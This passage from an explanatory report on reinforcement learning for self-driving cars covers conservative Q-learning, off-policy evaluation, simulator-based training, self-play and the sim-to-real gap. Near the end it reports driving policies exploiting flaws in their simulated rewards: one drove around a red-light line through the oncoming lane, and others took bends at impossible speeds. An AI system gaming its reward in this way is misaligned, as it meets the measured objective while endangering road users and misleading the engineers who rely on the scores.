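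Imitation learning can use the same recordings, but it copies whatever the drivers did. An offline learner scores their actions, usually by calculating rewards from the recorded positions and speeds, so it can learn to drive like the better of two recorded drivers. It can also combine one driver's smooth approach to a junction with another's well-timed turn, even if nobody in the recordings did both.

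A system that learns only from recorded driving cannot discover what lies outside the recordings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this approach, called offline learning, avoids the risks of exploration but performs less well because the system cannot search for better rewards.

### How the critic comes to overrate unseen actions

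Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. In the recordings, drivers in this situation wait behind the cyclist or brake to a stop, and none of them squeeze through the gap. When the opposite lane is clear, drivers overtake, and this earns a high reward.

The critic is a neural network, so it gives a value to every action, including those missing from the recorded data. Squeezing through resembles overtaking on a clear road, so the critic might rate it at 8, compared with 5 for waiting and 4 for stopping. The true value of squeezing through is far below zero. Training shifts the policy towards the highest-rated action, so it learns to squeeze through.

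The error then spreads to earlier moments, because the critic values each action partly by its estimate for the next one, and the new policy, not the recorded driver, chooses that next action. The false value of 8 raises the estimates for the earlier actions that brought the car up behind the cyclist. In live training, the car would sooner or later try to squeeze through, and the bad result would lower the estimate. No recording contains that action, so the estimate stays at 8 however long training continues. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) identifies this lack of correction as the central difficulty.

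As with SAFER's planner, this can happen even if the critic is unbiased. If it rates 100 equally good unseen actions with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, it will overrate its top choice by about 0.25 on average. If this happens at every step and the errors carry over from one state to the one before, the values of recorded actions can become too high by

$$\frac{\gamma \times 0.25}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.05} = 4.75$$

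with a discount factor of 0.95. Small errors in individual estimates can therefore produce a large error in the value of a whole drive.

### The conservative Q-learning penalty

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), deliberately lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. A common version trains the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2\Big]$$

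The last term is the ordinary learning rule, where Q̄ is an earlier copy of the critic. The part in large brackets is the penalty, and α sets its weight. The sum covers all possible actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest value the critic gives any action, so the penalty is large when the critic rates some other action well above the recorded one.

With the cyclist ahead, the values are 5 for waiting, 4 for stopping and 8 for squeezing through. If the recorded driver waited, the penalty is

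$$\log\big(e^5+e^4+e^8\big) - 5 \approx 8.07 - 5 = 3.07$$

Each training step pushes an action's value down in proportion to its share of the sum. Squeezing through makes up 94% of the sum, so it gets nearly all of the downward push, while the second part of the penalty pushes the value of waiting up. The ordinary learning rule keeps the value of waiting near what the data support, but there are no data on squeezing through to keep its value up. Once the value of squeezing through has fallen to 3, the penalty is only 0.41 and the policy chooses waiting.

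Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the critic's estimate of the policy's average value is unlikely to exceed the true value. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, so the critic may still overrate actions that are common in the data. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some probability of appearing in the recordings, but squeezing past the cyclist has none.

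*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α. If α is too low, the overestimates remain. According to *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024), the method often makes values too low, which makes the policy overly conservative. Here, "conservative" means close to the data, not cautious on the road. If the recordings contain almost no emergency stops, the penalty also lowers the value of an emergency stop.

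### Staying close to the recorded drivers

Another remedy is to restrict the policy without changing the critic. Training maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, much as Lu and colleagues added an imitation term to their reward. The penalty has to be light enough that the policy does more than imitate the recorded driving, but heavy enough to keep it from choosing actions whose value the critic overestimates.

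Noguchi and Yamamoto, at Toyota, measured the effect of this weight in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (2025). Their policy drove from camera images in a simulator built from real recordings, and in each test another vehicle suddenly cut in or blocked the way. The policy crashed in 87.3% of tests without the penalty, 29.9% with a weight of 0.1, and 48.8% with a weight of 1.

The researchers collected their training data by running noisy policies in the simulator, not by recording careful drivers. The data included crashes, so the exploration had already taken place in simulation. The penalty pulled the trained policy towards paths interpolated from human driving. When the researchers made it copy the noisy driving instead, it crashed in only 17.9% of the emergencies but completed 16% of its route in ordinary driving.

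A plan can be dangerous even when each manoeuvre in it is close to the recorded data. Recordings contain many lane changes, for example, but few made just as a neighbouring car accelerates into the space. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) therefore also penalise plans that would rarely occur together with the recorded movements of surrounding traffic.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old drives

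Before releasing a policy, a developer would like to know how it will perform. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from drives by someone else. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recordings in which the driver did what the new policy would be likely to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the formula. For recording *i*, with return *G_i*, the weight is a product over all its steps:

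$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,G_i$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the recorded driver to take an action, that step doubles the weight. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the recorded driver had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

Long recordings make the weights extreme. In ten seconds, a car makes 100 decisions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the driver to choose each recorded action, the weight is

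$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$$

If it is 10% less likely at each step, the weight is about 0.00003. The first recording counts about 500 million times as much as the second, although the two policies differ only slightly at any one step.

The amount of data needed depends on how much the policies differ overall. Suppose that at each step a driver chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses one of them 75% of the time. The squared ratio of the new policy's probability to the driver's averages 1.25 per step, or about 4.9 billion over 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving. As a rough guide, the developer would need that many ten-second recordings to learn as much as from one ten-second drive by the new policy. If the new policy chooses that action only 55% of the time, the number falls to 2.7 for ten seconds, but it is more than 10¹⁵⁵ for an hour.

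The method cannot evaluate an action that the recorded drivers never take (π_b = 0), because there is no recording of it to reweight. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explains that if the new policy always picks a single action in a given situation, a recording gets a weight of zero as soon as the driver does anything else. With continuous steering angles, the driver's action would almost never match the policy's exactly.

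When most weights are close to zero, the estimate tends to be too low. That makes the estimate conservative for a score on which higher is better, but it makes the car look safer than it is when the developer is estimating a crash rate.

Human drivers also don't supply the probabilities in the denominator, so a developer has to estimate them from the recordings. If each estimate is 1% too low, the weight after 100 steps is 2.7 times too large. Researchers have reduced the variance in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes dividing by the sum of the weights, which is less variable but biased. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the weights with a learned estimate of value. These methods still provide no data about actions that the recorded drivers never took.

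### A rule for accepting a new policy

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turn off-policy evaluation into a rule for accepting a policy. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable probability of error δ. The algorithm trains a candidate on part of the data and evaluates it on the rest. With the common *t*-test version, it accepts the candidate only if

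$$\hat J(\pi) - t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} \;\ge\; \rho_-$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted returns and *t* is the usual multiplier for the chosen confidence. If the candidate fails, the developer keeps the current policy.

Suppose a trip scores 1 if it involves no hard braking and 0 otherwise, and the current policy averages 0.95. A candidate has an estimated score of 0.97, and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 recorded trips and δ at 0.05, the lower bound is 0.97 − 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.937, so the rule rejects the candidate even though its estimated score is above 0.95. With 40,000 trips and the same estimate, the bound is 0.954 and the rule accepts the candidate.

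*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same idea to safety, using recordings from the policy already in use. This could be a useful check for frequent events such as hard braking, but it works badly for rare ones. If a crash occurs on one trip in a million, 40,000 trips have a 96% chance of containing none. Every recorded crash cost is then zero, so the estimated cost and its standard deviation are also zero, and any candidate would pass the *t*-test. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that extreme weights also make reliable confidence intervals hard to calculate.

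The probability of error also accumulates with each update. In a 2017 correction to the paper, Thomas gives the limit on that probability over *k* rounds as *k*δ. If a developer updates the policy weekly with δ at 0.05, the limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks and no guarantee remains. Keeping the limit at 5% for a year would require a δ of about 0.001 each week, and therefore more data or larger improvements. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, a toy control problem and digital marketing, none of which puts anyone in physical danger.

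### Results on driving data

Recent driving studies mostly test offline policies by letting them drive in simulation. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared CQL with imitation on recordings from Waymo's open motion dataset. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) then tested whether CQL improves if it trains more often on difficult moments. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several offline methods in the CARLA simulator. The table also includes results from the Toyota study and from Selim and colleagues.

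| Study | Training data | Baseline | Safety measure | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillen-Perez, CQL | Waymo recordings | Imitation with the same type of network | Scenarios with a collision | 31.1% → 4.1% | Closed-loop simulation |
| Guillen-Perez, difficult moments | Waymo recordings | CQL with uniform sampling | Scenarios with a collision | 16.0% → 5.5% | Closed-loop simulation |
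| Noguchi and Yamamoto | Noisy policies in a simulator | Best-balanced imitation policy | Collisions in emergencies | 38.2% → 29.9% | Closed-loop simulation |
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed simulator dataset | Other offline methods, including CQL | Success with 60 other vehicles | 85%, the highest | Closed-loop simulation |
| Selim and colleagues | Driving logs | Imitation with the same type of network | Overall score in hard scenes with reactive traffic | 68.2 → 72.9 | Closed-loop simulation, plus a truck on a test track |

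The fall in the collision rate from 31.1% to 4.1% is the largest improvement, but the baseline was poor, since the imitation policy succeeded in only 17.3% of scenarios. The CQL policy succeeded in 54.4% and neither succeeded nor crashed in about 40%. A collision in 4.1% of nine-second scenes amounts to about one every four minutes. In a different set-up on scenes from the same dataset, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports collisions in 0.44% of unseen scenes for policies that learned by trial and error in simulation.

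Guillen-Perez's second study shows how much the result depends on details other than the algorithm. It used a different network and reward, and plain CQL crashed in 16.0% of scenarios, about four times as often as in the first study. Guillen-Perez trained five simple imitation policies and measured how much their actions disagreed to find difficult moments. Training more often on the moments with the most disagreement reduced collisions to 5.5% and red-light violations from 15% to 2.5%.

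Both studies used the Waymax simulator. According to *V-Max* (2025), the simulator's other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow their recorded paths and adjust only their speed. *V-Max* describes the second option as too unrealistic to use. Neither option shows accurately how a driver would respond if another car cut in too closely.

The gain over a good imitation policy is smaller. Selim and colleagues found that plain offline reinforcement learning scored 70.1 in hard scenes with reactive traffic, compared with 68.2 for imitation. In randomly selected scenes with non-reactive traffic, it scored 90.7, slightly below imitation's 92.0. When traffic was reactive, only the version that also considered the surrounding traffic clearly improved on imitation in both hard and randomly selected scenes. They also used this policy to drive a full-sized truck on a snow-covered track,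 including while another vehicle overtook it. They describe this test as qualitative evidence and report no accident or intervention rates.

Tests against recordings alone can be misleading. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compared three policies for openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The one that learned only from recorded situations matched the recorded paths most closely, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the others, but it failed when it drove in simulation. The other two had learned in simulators from the consequences of their own actions, and they later worked in customers' cars.

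### What careful driving leaves out

Careful drivers rarely crash and rarely have to recover from a serious mistake. The dataset for Guillen-Perez's first study contained about 200,000 nine-second scenes, or 500 hours of driving, which is 15,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. At the reported human crash rate, that much driving has about a 3% chance of including even one crash. The reward function therefore has to define danger through measures such as time to collision, and the critic has to extrapolate from careful driving to estimate what happens after a serious mistake.

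*OnCue* (2026) shows how serious this gap can be. In 484 simulated tests where a road user emerged from behind an obstruction, a planner trained only on recordings hit that road user 78.4% of the time. Adding artificially generated scenarios to its training reduced this to 23.7%. But with this training, the planner also touched other road users more often, in 4.6% of tests instead of 0.4%, and drove more slowly when there was no hazard.

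Companies with large fleets can reply that their recordings contain far more than a public dataset does. At the reported human crash rate, 200 million miles of driving would include about 380 crashes and many more near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they show both a dangerous situation and a way out of it. About 2,500 of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected involved avoiding an obstacle.

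Their results support this reply, although they trained the policy by ranking possible paths rather than by Q-learning. In unprotected left turns, where the car has to cross oncoming traffic, the success rate rose from 43% for the deployed model to 72% after retraining. In one reconstructed scene, the deployed model braked too weakly and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time. But simply copying the takeovers made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in, and the best version succeeded in only 51% of scenes where it had to pass an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic. In all these tests, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements.

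Ren and colleagues also found that training should replace only some of the recorded paths. Their method replaced 34% of the recorded paths in the six seconds before a takeover. When they removed the limits on replacement, the share rose to 78% and the success rate fell by two percentage points.

A recording of a takeover also leaves out part of what a learner needs to know, because it shows the correction but not what would have happened without it. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) raises a related concern about expert software that takes over too early. A training method with earlier takeovers collected about three times as many samples as the researchers' own method but produced a worse policy. The researchers suspect that the early takeovers kept the car out of the dangerous situations it most needed to learn from.

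Fleet recordings therefore remove much of the objection for dangers that occur regularly, such as cut-ins and difficult turns. They are less useful for hazards that the fleet has rarely encountered and for manoeuvres that neither its drivers nor its software has ever tried. Collecting more miles of the same careful driving would not add examples of those untried manoeuvres.

### The first untested actions

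A policy that never departs from recorded behaviour cannot do much better than the recorded drivers. If it departs, its new actions are untested until it drives. Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy's own actions may also take it into states that are missing from the data.

If a new policy makes one decision in a thousand that no recorded driver would have made in that situation, it makes 36 such decisions an hour, which is as many as the epsilon-greedy car makes at random with ε at 0.001. These decisions should be much safer on average than random ones, because the policy chooses actions that the critic rates highly. But when the critic's rating is wrong, the policy repeats the mistake every time the situation comes up, in every car that runs the release.

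Testers can at least look for such mistakes in simulation before release. Selim and colleagues suggest letting the policy keep learning from the results of its own driving so that it can adapt to traffic situations missing from the recordings. On a public road, this further learning would bring back the live trials that offline learning removed.

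## Exploring in simulation

Simulation lets a policy keep learning from its own driving without live trials. The policy can try any action, crash and start again from the same moment. But simulators tend to be least accurate when a car does something unusual, as it does when exploring.

### From a recorded scene to an updated policy

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images. They started with imitation learning on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then picked 4,305 short recordings of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each as a three-dimensional scene, keeping 337 for testing.

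The rebuilding method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. It can then render the scene from nearby positions that the camera never occupied, so the simulated car still receives images when it leaves the recorded path.

One simulated drive is called a rollout. The policy receives the rendered images and gives one probability distribution for steering and another for speed. The car draws an action from each, covering the next half-second, and a simple formula moves it:

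$$x' = x + v\cos\psi\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + v\sin\psi\,\Delta t, \qquad \psi' = \psi + \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta\,\Delta t$$

Here *v* is the speed, ψ the direction the car points, δ the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. The formula leaves out tyre grip, so the simulated car cannot skid. At 20 m/s, with 2.8 metres between the axles, turning the wheels by 10 degrees produces a sideways acceleration of about 25 m/s², well over twice what ordinary tyres can sustain.

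The car receives a penalty if it hits a moving road user, hits a stationary object, strays too far from the human driver's path or points too far away from the human's direction. Any of these ends the rollout. Training then has to work out which earlier actions deserve the blame. It compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

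*V* is the critic's estimate of the return from a state, δ_t is now the surprise at step *t*, and λ sets how far back the blame extends. The result, Â, is the advantage of the action. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1 and the critic's estimates at the last three decisions before it were −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.9, the advantages of the three actions are −0.79, −0.66 and −0.40. The earliest action gets the most blame because the critic's estimate at that point still implied that a crash was unlikely.

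The update uses PPO, which limits how far the policy can move at once. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, if an action had a probability of 30% and a negative advantage, reducing its probability below 24% does not improve the objective further. After a fixed number of updates, the software sends the new policy to all the simulators, which use it to produce new rollouts.

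Gao and colleagues mixed these updates with further imitation. Imitation alone led to collisions in 22.9% of the test scenes, and reinforcement learning alone in 14.3%. Four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation worked best, with collisions in 30 of the 337 scenes (8.9%). Eight steps led to collisions in 12.5%. The best of three existing imitation methods led to collisions in 27.0%.

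Trial and error achieved this only with hints added to the objective. The hints shift probability directly towards braking when the collision is ahead, or towards steering away from an object at the side. Without them, the policy collided in 24.9% of scenes, no better than imitation.

### Traffic that replays a recording

In *RAD*, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) also replayed recorded movements, on a larger scale, at Zoox, an American robotaxi company. Their simulator used positions and speeds instead of images. After learning by imitation, the policy collided or left its route in 19.85% of ten-second scenes from San Francisco. After 2.5 billion steps of reinforcement learning, this fell to 0.88%, or about once every 19 minutes.

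Harmel and colleagues compare their Zoox result with earlier Waymo work by Lu and colleagues. On a similar random selection, Waymo's combination of imitation and rewards failed in 2.81% of scenes, plain imitation in 3.64% and reinforcement learning alone in 5.60%. Another imitation method, which trains in closed loop, failed in only 2.45%, so the combination had an advantage only in harder scenes. The Zoox result is better than all of these, although each company used its own recordings.

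Replay is accurate as long as the car does roughly what the recorded driver did. If the car explores by braking early and slows to 8 m/s, while the recorded car 15 metres behind continues at 12 m/s, the recorded car hits it less than four seconds later. A real driver behind would usually have slowed down, but training still penalises the braking. Gao and colleagues' hints make this worse, because they push the policy to accelerate when a collision comes from behind.

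The opposite error is more dangerous. If the simulated car pulls out in front of a recorded vehicle that happened to slow down for another reason, the vehicle appears to give way, and the policy learns that pulling out works. Harmel and colleagues' policy covered 21% more distance than the human drivers in the same time, so it was often somewhere the recorded drivers had not expected a car.

### Traffic that follows rules

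Simulated drivers can instead react by a formula. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car in front and the speed Δ*v* at which the gap is closing. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give it as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

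The driver's desired speed is *v*₀ and desired gap is *s*\*, which depends on a minimum gap *s*₀ and a time gap *T*. The constants *a* and *b* are the driver's normal acceleration and braking, and δ here is an exponent, often 4.

Suppose a learning car cuts in 8 metres ahead of an IDM car travelling at 20 m/s, and is 6 m/s slower. With ordinary values (*v*₀ = 30 m/s, *s*₀ = 2 metres, *T* = 1.5 seconds, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2 m/s²), the formula gives a braking rate of about 100 m/s², more than ten times what a car can do, so simulators cap it. With a cap of 6 m/s², the IDM car still reacts at once, and the gap shrinks by only 3 metres. A human driver who needs one second to react would lose another 6 metres and hit the learning car, so the simulation rewards a manoeuvre that would cause a crash on the road.

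Xiaomi's *DriveZero* replays the recorded vehicles in half of its training scenes and controls them with an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in the other half. Pedestrians always follow the recording. The simulator ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 graphics processors, starting from 922,703 recorded scenes. Each rollout lasted 22 seconds, and training took 2,400 updates in about 21 hours. If every update used a full rollout from every world, training covered roughly 330 years of simulated driving.

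Some vehicles enter a recording late, and one could appear on top of the exploring car if that car has left its recorded position. The simulator therefore adds a late vehicle only while the exploring car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of the human driver's position and heading at that moment, and only if the vehicle would not overlap with another road user. This prevents impossible crashes, but a car that explores far from the human's path may meet less traffic.

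The reward is designed so that good driving in one respect cannot make up for bad driving in another:

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

*h* is the penalty for a serious event such as a collision, *d* is 1 if that event ends the rollout, and *g* is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six *q* values are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule-following and comfort. Their product is 0.53 if all six are 0.9, and zero if any one of them is zero.

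The policy trained this way, DriveRL, scored higher than the recorded human drivers on the nuPlan benchmark, which combines safety, progress, rule-following and comfort into a score from 0 to 100.

| Test scenes | Other vehicles | Recorded human | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Replayed | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Standard | IDM | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Hard | Replayed | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard | IDM | 68.8 | 89.2 |
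| Random | Replayed | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Random | IDM | 75.9 | 95.0 |

The fairer comparison uses replayed traffic, where the policy outscores the human recording by 0.5 to 4 points. The margins are larger with IDM traffic, but a recording cannot respond to vehicles that now behave differently, so its score drops. The larger margins therefore do not show that the policy is much better than a person.

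The camera-only policy learned from real images to copy DriveRL's paths and was never run in this simulator. On a separate benchmark, copying DriveRL scored slightly lower than copying humans (93.6 against 93.9). It scored higher, at 94.4, only when DriveRL also supplied paths to destinations the human had not chosen, which no recording could provide.

### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the learning policy also drive the other vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the main advantage, which is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes.

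At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues took this furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users at random on maps with 136 km of road and gave each one a destination. Each also received its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No road user could observe another's weights. The policy learned without any human driving data. It drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days, for less than $5 per million km.

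Their results show how much bad driving this kind of learning involves. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, the early policy left its lane and crashed. After 3 million km, cars in the far lane still could not merge reliably. It took about 90 million km before all the cars could. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 30 mph would need about two years to cover that distance, and most of the crashes would come early.

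The finished policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, so the figure measures how safely the copies interact with each other. The researchers had also reduced the random errors in the cars' movements.

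A test in Waymax, which used recorded scenes and vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is more informative. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and judged that their policy could have avoided five. In 41.7% of the collisions, the policy's car already overlapped with another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began. In 55.6%, an IDM vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. These results support the policy, but they also mean that the simulated vehicles often didn't behave like real drivers.

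In self-play, copies of a driving policy can settle on habits that work among themselves but fail with people. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found examples when they trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it. In each of 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road and another came from a side road where it had to give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of tests. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

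The same policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of tests. Its training included no reward for yielding to pedestrians.

Adding human driving data can reduce collisions, but training on more maps can reduce them further. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps collided with IDM traffic in 34.6% of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations reduced this to 22.4%, while self-play on 50,000 maps without human data reduced it to 7.6%. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also trains by self-play, but a separate safety layer checks the plans for collisions before the truck follows one.

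### Unfamiliar views and imagined futures

Software can accurately render only the parts of a rebuilt scene that the cameras recorded. Gao and colleagues list unobserved views, low light and pedestrians, whose bodies bend as they move, as weak points. They end a simulated drive when the car strays too far from the human driver's path, because the images usually become noisy after that. The car can therefore explore only near that path, where it can practise braking for a cyclist but cannot learn much about swerving into the opposite lane.

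World models, like the one SAFER plans with, avoid rebuilding each scene. Those that predict camera images can produce views that nobody recorded. Waymo presented a world model for simulation in February 2026, and its automated critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles. But world models predict from patterns in their training data, so when a plan is unlike anything in that data, they may produce convincing video of something that would not happen.

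Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, use this weakness as a guide to exploration. Their world model learned only from expert driving, so it predicts familiar manoeuvres confidently and is uncertain about unfamiliar ones. They measure the uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions and turn it into a novelty score *b* between 0 and 1. A plan earns a bonus for novelty only if its ordinary driving score *P*, which covers collisions, comfort and progress, exceeds a threshold δ:

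$$R = \begin{cases} P + \lambda b & \text{if } P > \delta \\ P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. A plan that copies the human has *P* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.1, so it scores 0.96. A plan that passes a parked van on a different line has *P* = 0.93 and *b* = 0.6, so it scores 0.99 and training favours it. A more unusual plan with *P* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.9 gets no bonus, so its score stays at 0.85.

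The novelty score distinguishes new manoeuvres from trivial changes. In 1,000 scenes of driving straight ahead, changing only the car's speed moved its path by 5.8 metres on average but produced a novelty score of 0.04. Changing direction moved the path by only 2.2 metres but produced a score of 0.29.

The effect on driving was small. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary score alone raised the policy's benchmark result from 88.50 to 90.19. Adding the bonus raised it to 90.36 with a threshold of 0.9, the best of the four the researchers tried. Thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 gave between 90.21 and 90.25. About 99% of the sampled plans already scored above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 excluded almost none of them. Differences this small could be due to chance.

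The threshold is also only as reliable as the safety score, *P*. Sheng and colleagues calculate *P* in NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the car. Their reactions matter most when a plan is unusual, so the method rewards unusual plans using a score that is least reliable for them. The policy also never carries out its plans during training, which the researchers acknowledge gives it little chance to learn how to recover from situations it has created.

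### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap for a policy π is the difference between its performance in the two settings:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

To measure the gap between simulation and real driving directly, engineers have to run the same frozen policy in simulation and on comparable real roads. As with any road test, this is quick for frequent events such as hard braking but takes hundreds of millions of miles for deaths, and developers hoped simulation would make that much road driving unnecessary.

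Researchers therefore often use substitutes, such as checking how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. On a Waymo benchmark for this, Apple's self-play policy scored 0.62 for realism and beat several models trained on human data. Such a test covers normal driving, so a good result does not show how drivers would respond to an exploratory swerve.

Another substitute is to move the policy to a different simulator. When Sisask and colleagues moved theirs to CARLA, where cars respond less directly to commands, it steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They remedied this by multiplying every steering and acceleration command during training by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, so the policy had to cope with cars that respond differently. If changing simulators can keep a policy from making progress, moving it to a real car plausibly could too.

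Varying the simulator in this way is called domain randomisation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists vehicle mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip among the properties to vary. Cameras need a similar adjustment. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a camera-based policy trained through self-play, once adapted to realistic images, scored 14.6 points higher than plain imitation on a benchmark of rebuilt scenes. Randomisation works well for quantities with a known range, such as grip, but nobody has a comparable range for how a driver may respond to a car that behaves oddly.

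A simulator can also be accurate on average but wrong about the maneuvers that training favors. Suppose a cautious merge scores 0.80 both in simulation and on the road. An aggressive merge scores 0.95 in simulation, where the other cars always brake in time, but 0.50 on the road. If engineers check the simulator against recordings of ordinary drivers, who rarely merge aggressively, they will find it accurate. Training will still choose the aggressive merge because it scores higher in simulation.

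In Tartu, a simulator marked each red light with a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found this manoeuvre in about 16% of them. In earlier experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. Engineers can correct such errors once they notice them, but a slightly optimistic assumption about other drivers' brakes is harder to notice than a strange manoeuvre.

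Nearly all these systems model pedestrians poorly. In *RAD* and *DriveZero* they repeat recorded movements, and in the Tartu simulator they follow fixed paths. In Apple's study they do react, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they share a model of motion with cars. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate models and trains them together. In CARLA, people who dart into the road without reacting to the car accounted for 20% of the violations by Apple's policy. A real pedestrian may hesitate, step back or wave the car on. A policy that has never encountered this behaviour has to learn it elsewhere, and pedestrians have the least protection if it makes a mistake.

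### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Jang and colleagues put controllers trained this way on 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in what they describe as the largest test of its kind up to 2023. The controllers had the narrow aim of damping waves of braking. On a busy highway, one driver who brakes slightly too hard can set off a wave that grows as it travels backwards through the traffic.

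The learning car trained in a single simulated lane. It followed a car that replayed a speed recording from Interstate 24, and 24 IDM cars drove behind it. The researchers added random noise to the IDM cars' acceleration so that waves would form. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the project, explains that the reward also counted the fuel used by the cars behind. Otherwise, the learning car might have saved fuel for itself by making those cars use more.

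This task avoids the worst faults of replayed traffic. Drivers seldom respond to the car behind them, so the recorded leader would have driven much the same way whatever the learning car did. The cars behind the learning car do need to react, and they are controlled by rules rather than replayed. But a single lane leaves out lane changes, and a car that keeps a longer gap to smooth the traffic encourages other drivers to move into that gap.

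On the highway, the cars used controllers that the researchers had already trained and validated in simulation. The controllers set only the speed, so they could not swerve or try a different path. A central server sent each car a target speed based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes. The test ran during peak hours over several days.

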